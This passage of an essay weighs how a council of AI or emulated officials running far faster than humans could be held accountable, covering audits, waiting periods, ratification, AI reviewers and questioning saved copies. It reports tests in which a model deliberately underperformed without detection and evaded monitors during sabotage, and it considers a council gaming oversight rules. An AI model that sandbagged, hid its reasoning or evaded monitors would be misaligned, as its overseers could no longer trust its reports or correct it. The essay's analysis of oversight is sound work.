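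Lazar adds that accountability after the fact depends on this kind of publicity, since people cannot punish a breach they cannot detect. In his view, those in power must be able to explain a decision when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow, but they need not explain every decision. Sometimes they can explain how a system decides instead of justifying single decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, but allows "credible substitutes" for reasons that people cannot access.

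Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, thinks government can make routine, well-defined decisions faster even if human beings stay slow. He worries that governments would come to prefer such decisions to the slow and messy ones that need judgement.

The essay *Rapid fire governance* proposes a more concrete design. It starts from the premise that AI will by default strengthen the US executive far more than Congress or the courts. Congress would therefore get AI systems as strong as the executive's, with as much computing power, to read all the inputs, reasoning and outputs of the executive's systems minute by minute. If Congress's systems found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could stop paying for the executive's computing. The essay argues that Congress would have to act fast, because a month's delay might be equivalent to years of subversion.

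### A thousand to one

A month outside the council would be three years inside it at a speed-up factor of 36, and about 83 years at Hanson's factor of 1,000.

| | For the council's members | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A debate as long as the Philadelphia convention | 116 days | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| A wait as long as the Federal Reserve's for its transcripts | 5 years | 44 hours |
| A one-hour hearing before a parliamentary committee | 42 days | 1 hour |
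| A month's review | 83 years | 1 month |
| A four-year term of office | 4,000 years | 4 years |

The accountability of a council of AI or emulated officials depends on how much its members can think and say in a month, whatever the month feels like to them. Nobody knows what it would feel like. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, finds no account of felt duration that plausibly makes it affect how good or bad an experience is.

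If a council ran 1,000 times faster than humans and debated around the clock, with one member speaking at a time at 150 words a minute by the members' own clock, it would produce 216 million words a day. A person who reads 240 words a minute for eight hours gets through 115,200, so keeping up would take 1,875 full-time readers. If the members split into ten committees that met at the same time, it would take ten times as many readers.

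Speed also limits how far apart the members can be. Hanson estimates that emulations running at this speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to meet normally. A remark sent at the speed of light from Washington to San Francisco would take about thirteen seconds of the members' time to arrive. A national council would therefore probably keep its hardware in one place, and whoever guarded the building could switch the council off.

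One advantage of speed is that the public could see records sooner. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay in publishing transcripts protects its members' candour but makes the public wait. A fast council could give its members the same five years, as they experience time, and publish everything in under two days, though the public would then receive nearly 400 million words.

### Five conditions for answering later

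Publishing so much text would not make anyone answer for it. Accountability after the fact, as Bovens defines it, would need at least these conditions at such a speed:

- a complete and faithful record
- a reader able to understand it
- members who can still answer for what they did
- a decision that somebody can still reverse
- a review that finishes before further decisions build on this one

A complete record is easy to store, since 216 million words take up little more than a gigabyte as plain text. Making it faithful is much harder, because the members' speeches may not show what moved them. With AI systems, the best evidence of that has been the reasoning they write before they act. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and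 is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection during acts of sabotage.

Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to hide something. The company saw no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary text, and reports that the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. A council of such models might therefore behave better than a council of older ones and still leave a worse record of its deliberations.

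Kahn (2026) describes a related concern in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*. Reasoning models usually write out each step as text and then read it back. Part of Astra instead passes its results through the same layers several times before writing anything, so some of its reasoning leaves no text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleagues say they limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worry less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Emulated officials might also leave gaps in the record. Hanson thinks they could read the surface of one another's minds by matching the states of their brains, and such a conversation would contain no words to transcribe.

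A faithful record would still need readers who understood it. Each of the 1,875 readers would know only a small piece of the debate, and nobody would notice that an argument made in the morning contradicted one made in the evening. Lazar's standard makes the task easier, since citizens need only understand enough to judge whether the council used its power properly. An explanation of how the council works might be enough for many small decisions, but a decision to go to war would need its own explanation. Lazar accepts that the right level of detail depends partly on the stakes.

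The members would also have to be available for questioning. A committee chair who takes twenty seconds to ask a question would give a fast official more than five hours to compose an answer. Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed, so a law could require officials to testify at human pace. While an official testified for an hour, her colleagues would carry on without her for six weeks of their own time.

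The prospect of a hearing would also do little to restrain members if they experienced the month before it as 83 years. If they cared 10 per cent less about a penalty for each year they had to wait, one that came a month later by outside clocks would influence them less than one five-thousandth as much as an immediate one. AI members might not discount the future as humans do, and they could be built not to. If they did discount it that way, a council might ignore almost anything the public threatened to do next month.

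Some decisions are easy to reverse. A legislature can restore last year's tax rate and refund the difference, but it can't take back a published secret or a launched missile. A sensible rule would let reversible decisions take effect at once and hold back the others, but a council that sorted its own decisions would have a motive to call most of them reversible.

Later decisions can also make an earlier one hard to undo. Suppose the council makes one decision per week of its own time. While outsiders spent a month reviewing the first, it would make about 4,300 more. If only one in twenty of those relied on the first, overturning it would unsettle more than 200 others. Sandberg makes a comparable point about empires, which cannot hold together if a rebellious province can entrench itself before the capital's army arrives. A fast council could entrench itself without rebelling, simply by continuing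 to work.

### Reading one session in a hundred

Auditors could read a random sample of the council's sessions instead of all of them. Suppose each session lasts an hour for the members and 3.6 seconds for people outside. The council holds 24,000 sessions a day, and after each day ends the auditors draw 1 per cent of them by lot. Those 240 sessions would contain about 2.2 million words, which nineteen people could read in a working day.

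Suppose that members break a rule in 300 of these sessions. Each session has a 99 per cent chance of escaping the draw, so the chance that all 300 escape is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditors would therefore see at least one violation about 95 per cent of the time. If the members broke the rule only once, the auditors would see it 1 per cent of the time.

| Sessions in which members break the rule | Chance of catching it, reading 1% (19 readers) | Chance of catching it, reading 10% (188 readers) |
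|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% |

Random audits are good at finding habits, such as a council regularly ignoring objections from one region, but almost useless for catching a single corrupt bargain. A penalty could still deter one, but if the chance of getting caught is 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be more than a hundred times the gain.

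The figures also assume that a reader recognises every breach she sees. If she recognises only half, the chance of catching a practice repeated in 300 sessions falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Since 300 consecutive sessions would take eighteen minutes, the practice could be well established before anyone drew the first sample.

Auditors could improve their odds by reading every session that ended in a major decision and randomly sampling the rest. Members who wanted privacy would then have a reason to settle matters in minor sessions, much as American commissioners began talking in pairs when their meetings became public. Auditors would still have some chance of finding those conversations in their sample.

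In a 1984 article about how Congress supervises federal agencies, the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this kind of supervision a police patrol and contrasted it with fire alarms. On patrol, legislators inspect some of an agency's work themselves to look for wrongdoing. With alarms, they give citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, which take less of their time and direct them to the problems their supporters care about.

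Alarms can catch a single act that a patrol would probably miss, as long as the act hurts someone who notices and knows where to complain. If a council ran 1,000 times faster than people, alarms would usually come late. In the week it might take people to feel the effects of a bad rule, the council would have had nineteen subjective years to act on it.

AI might make the alarms quicker. Andrew Hall, a political economist interviewed in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, imagines a "digital twin" that shares a citizen's values and follows politics for her, because most people are too busy to pay attention. If everyone had one, lobbyists would lose some of the advantage they have when only they are watching. But a million such agents could send a million complaints in a morning, and the humans judging those complaints would need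 a way to choose which to read.

### Waiting periods

A law could keep the council's decisions from taking effect for a month. Like the trading pauses adopted after the 2010 crash, the delay would work even if nobody yet knew what was wrong. Outsiders could object before a decision took effect, so nothing would need reversing.

The wait need not mean 83 years of further decisions. The law could require the members to be switched off for the month, and they would notice no gap. It could instead let them work on unrelated matters, which would preserve much of the benefit of their speed. But a wait delays decisions without limiting how many there are. If the council submitted a thousand on the same morning, the public would have about 44 minutes for each, counting nights. The law would therefore also need to limit the number of decisions.

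Waiting is most dangerous when a rival does not wait. Sandberg points out that where the fastest competitor takes everything, speed matters more than quality, and safety suffers. He puts a nuclear missile's flight time at about thirty minutes between Moscow and Washington and five between Islamabad and Delhi. A government would almost certainly exempt emergencies from the wait, and the council would usually be the first to know whether there was one. The law could make emergency measures expire after a few days unless humans renewed them, but that would be too late for any that could not be undone.

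Decisions that cost more than a set amount, for example, could trigger an automatic hold. Sandberg warns that such rules stop only the events their designers described in advance and can create a false sense of security. A council that knew the threshold could also split a large project into parts that each fell below it.

### Ratification and published reasons

Human ratification would let the council draft at any speed while people decided at their own pace, roughly as the state conventions did after the Philadelphia convention. Volume would be a problem here too. If a human commission could write one good law a year, a council of the same size running a thousand times faster could write a thousand. A parliament that sat 200 days a year would have to consider five a day, and its members would soon be approving texts they had not read.

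They could instead ratify the council's general mandate and let the council decide particular cases. Sandberg notes that human societies already work in layers, with constitutions that change more slowly than the laws and policies made under them. Ratifying only the mandate would reduce the workload, but a mandate loose enough to cover unexpected cases would also allow many decisions that its authors would have refused.

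Even a well-rested parliament would be at a disadvantage against a council that could predict its votes. The Philadelphia delegates misjudged what the public would accept when they left out a bill of rights. A fast council could check thousands of drafts against its predictions of how each legislator would vote, then submit the one it liked best among those it expected to pass. If its predictions were accurate, ratification would never fail, and voters would get only the concessions needed to secure it.

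Published reasons, which Mansbridge recommends for human committees, would take up much less of the public's time. They also come close to what Lazar asks for, because citizens could follow the explanation and, if the transcript stayed available, consult it for more.

The weakness of published reasons is that a false or selective statement could be very persuasive. Published reasons keep a court honest partly because the losing lawyers are about as capable as the judges and have the same papers. An ordinary citizen would be far less capable than a fast council. The council could have spent the equivalent of months rehearsing its statement against every objection it expected, and a fact it chose to leave out might lie anywhere in its 216 million words a day. Published reasons would therefore need a critic that could read as fast as the council wrote.

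### Reviewers as fast as the council

AI reviewers could read the whole debate as it happened, which would meet the condition about timing and part of the condition about understanding. This is the idea behind the automated inspectors in *Rapid fire governance*. Hanson describes a similar role for short-lived copies of police officers, who could study private information and report only the crimes they found.

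A reviewer's accusations are easier to check than its silence. If it reports that the council ignored evidence about a dam, it can point to the relevant ten pages, and a human can check the claim in half an hour without having to trust the reviewer much. If it reports nothing, a human has to either read everything to confirm that nothing was wrong or trust the reviewer completely.

*Rapid fire governance* proposes two answers to the question of who reviews the reviewers. The first is a "trust relay", in which humans would vet an early generation of AI systems while people still did most of the work of building them, and each generation would then vet the next. The second is to have several such chains from independent developers, whose AI systems would audit one another, because one bad link would break a single chain.

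This design depends mainly on the reviewers making independent mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss a given kind of misconduct 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it in only one case in a thousand. But if 5 per cent of misconduct is of a kind that none of them can recognise, because their makers trained them on similar data, they will together miss just over 5 per cent, and adding more such reviewers will not bring the figure below 5. Rival companies train their models in similar ways, so their models seem likely to share some blind spots. In METR's investigation, the AI readers tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and they were copies of the same model as some of the attackers.

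The reviewers' makers could also interfere. Hall says that a document is not an effective safeguard if the company building the AI can change it whenever it wants, and the same is true of a reviewer that its maker can quietly update.

*Rapid fire governance* proposes that AI systems auditing the companies that build them forget what they saw once they find nothing wrong, to protect trade secrets. Applying the same rule to audits of a council would reassure members who fear leaks, but it would weaken the audits. Some misconduct consists of acts that are each defensible, such as ruling against one region in all 300 close cases, and an auditor that forgot each case could not notice the pattern. It also could not explain later why it had passed something it should have stopped.

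### Questioning a saved copy

Investigators could question an emulated official in a way they cannot question a human, by waking a copy of her saved on the day of the decision. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save such a copy at least every five minutes of their own time, which is every 0.3 seconds of ordinary time for an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human. He expects archived copies to help courts establish what somebody knew and intended.

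This would partly solve the problem of members who can no longer answer. By the time a one-month review ends, the official has lived through 83 more years and may barely remember the vote. The saved copy remembers it from minutes ago. Investigators could also put the same question to several copies in different ways and compare the answers, and the official could not coach them afterward. Investigators could do something similar with an AI system if its owner keeps the exact version that acted. METR could not do this in July, because OpenAI had locked away the model behind most of the attack.

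Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer into which two emulations each put a copy of themselves. An official's copy can tell a doubter's copy everything, and the computer then releases only a yes or no. This lets the official show the doubter that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know". It could settle disputes over secrets that the council had good reason to keep. But a human citizen has no copy to send, so she would have to trust an AI delegate to go in her place. She would also get a verdict without reasons, like the job candidate whom Ferejohn's colleagues rejected by secret ballot.

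A copy can lie as well as the original could. It has the same loyalties, and an official who expected investigators to question it could have prepared her story before the copy was saved. Repeated questioning would catch some careless liars, but probably not a careful one whose copies all remembered the same story. An official who feared what her copies would reveal might also avoid learning awkward facts, and the council would then decide with less information.

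There is also a moral objection. Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds might be sentient or have some other claim to moral or political status. If so, interrogating a hundred copies of a person and ending each one afterwards could be a worse wrong than the one under investigation. Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting an afternoon, not as death. But he is predicting the attitudes of people who do not exist, and officials might reasonably refuse to serve on those terms.

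The investigators would also have to decide whom to punish. The copy remembers the decision but has no office to lose. The official still in office has lived through 83 more years than the copy, and Sandberg argues that identity depends more on how much somebody has changed than on how much time has passed. Bovens thinks it fairest to judge officials on the part they played, but by then the official might have little in common with the person who made the decision.
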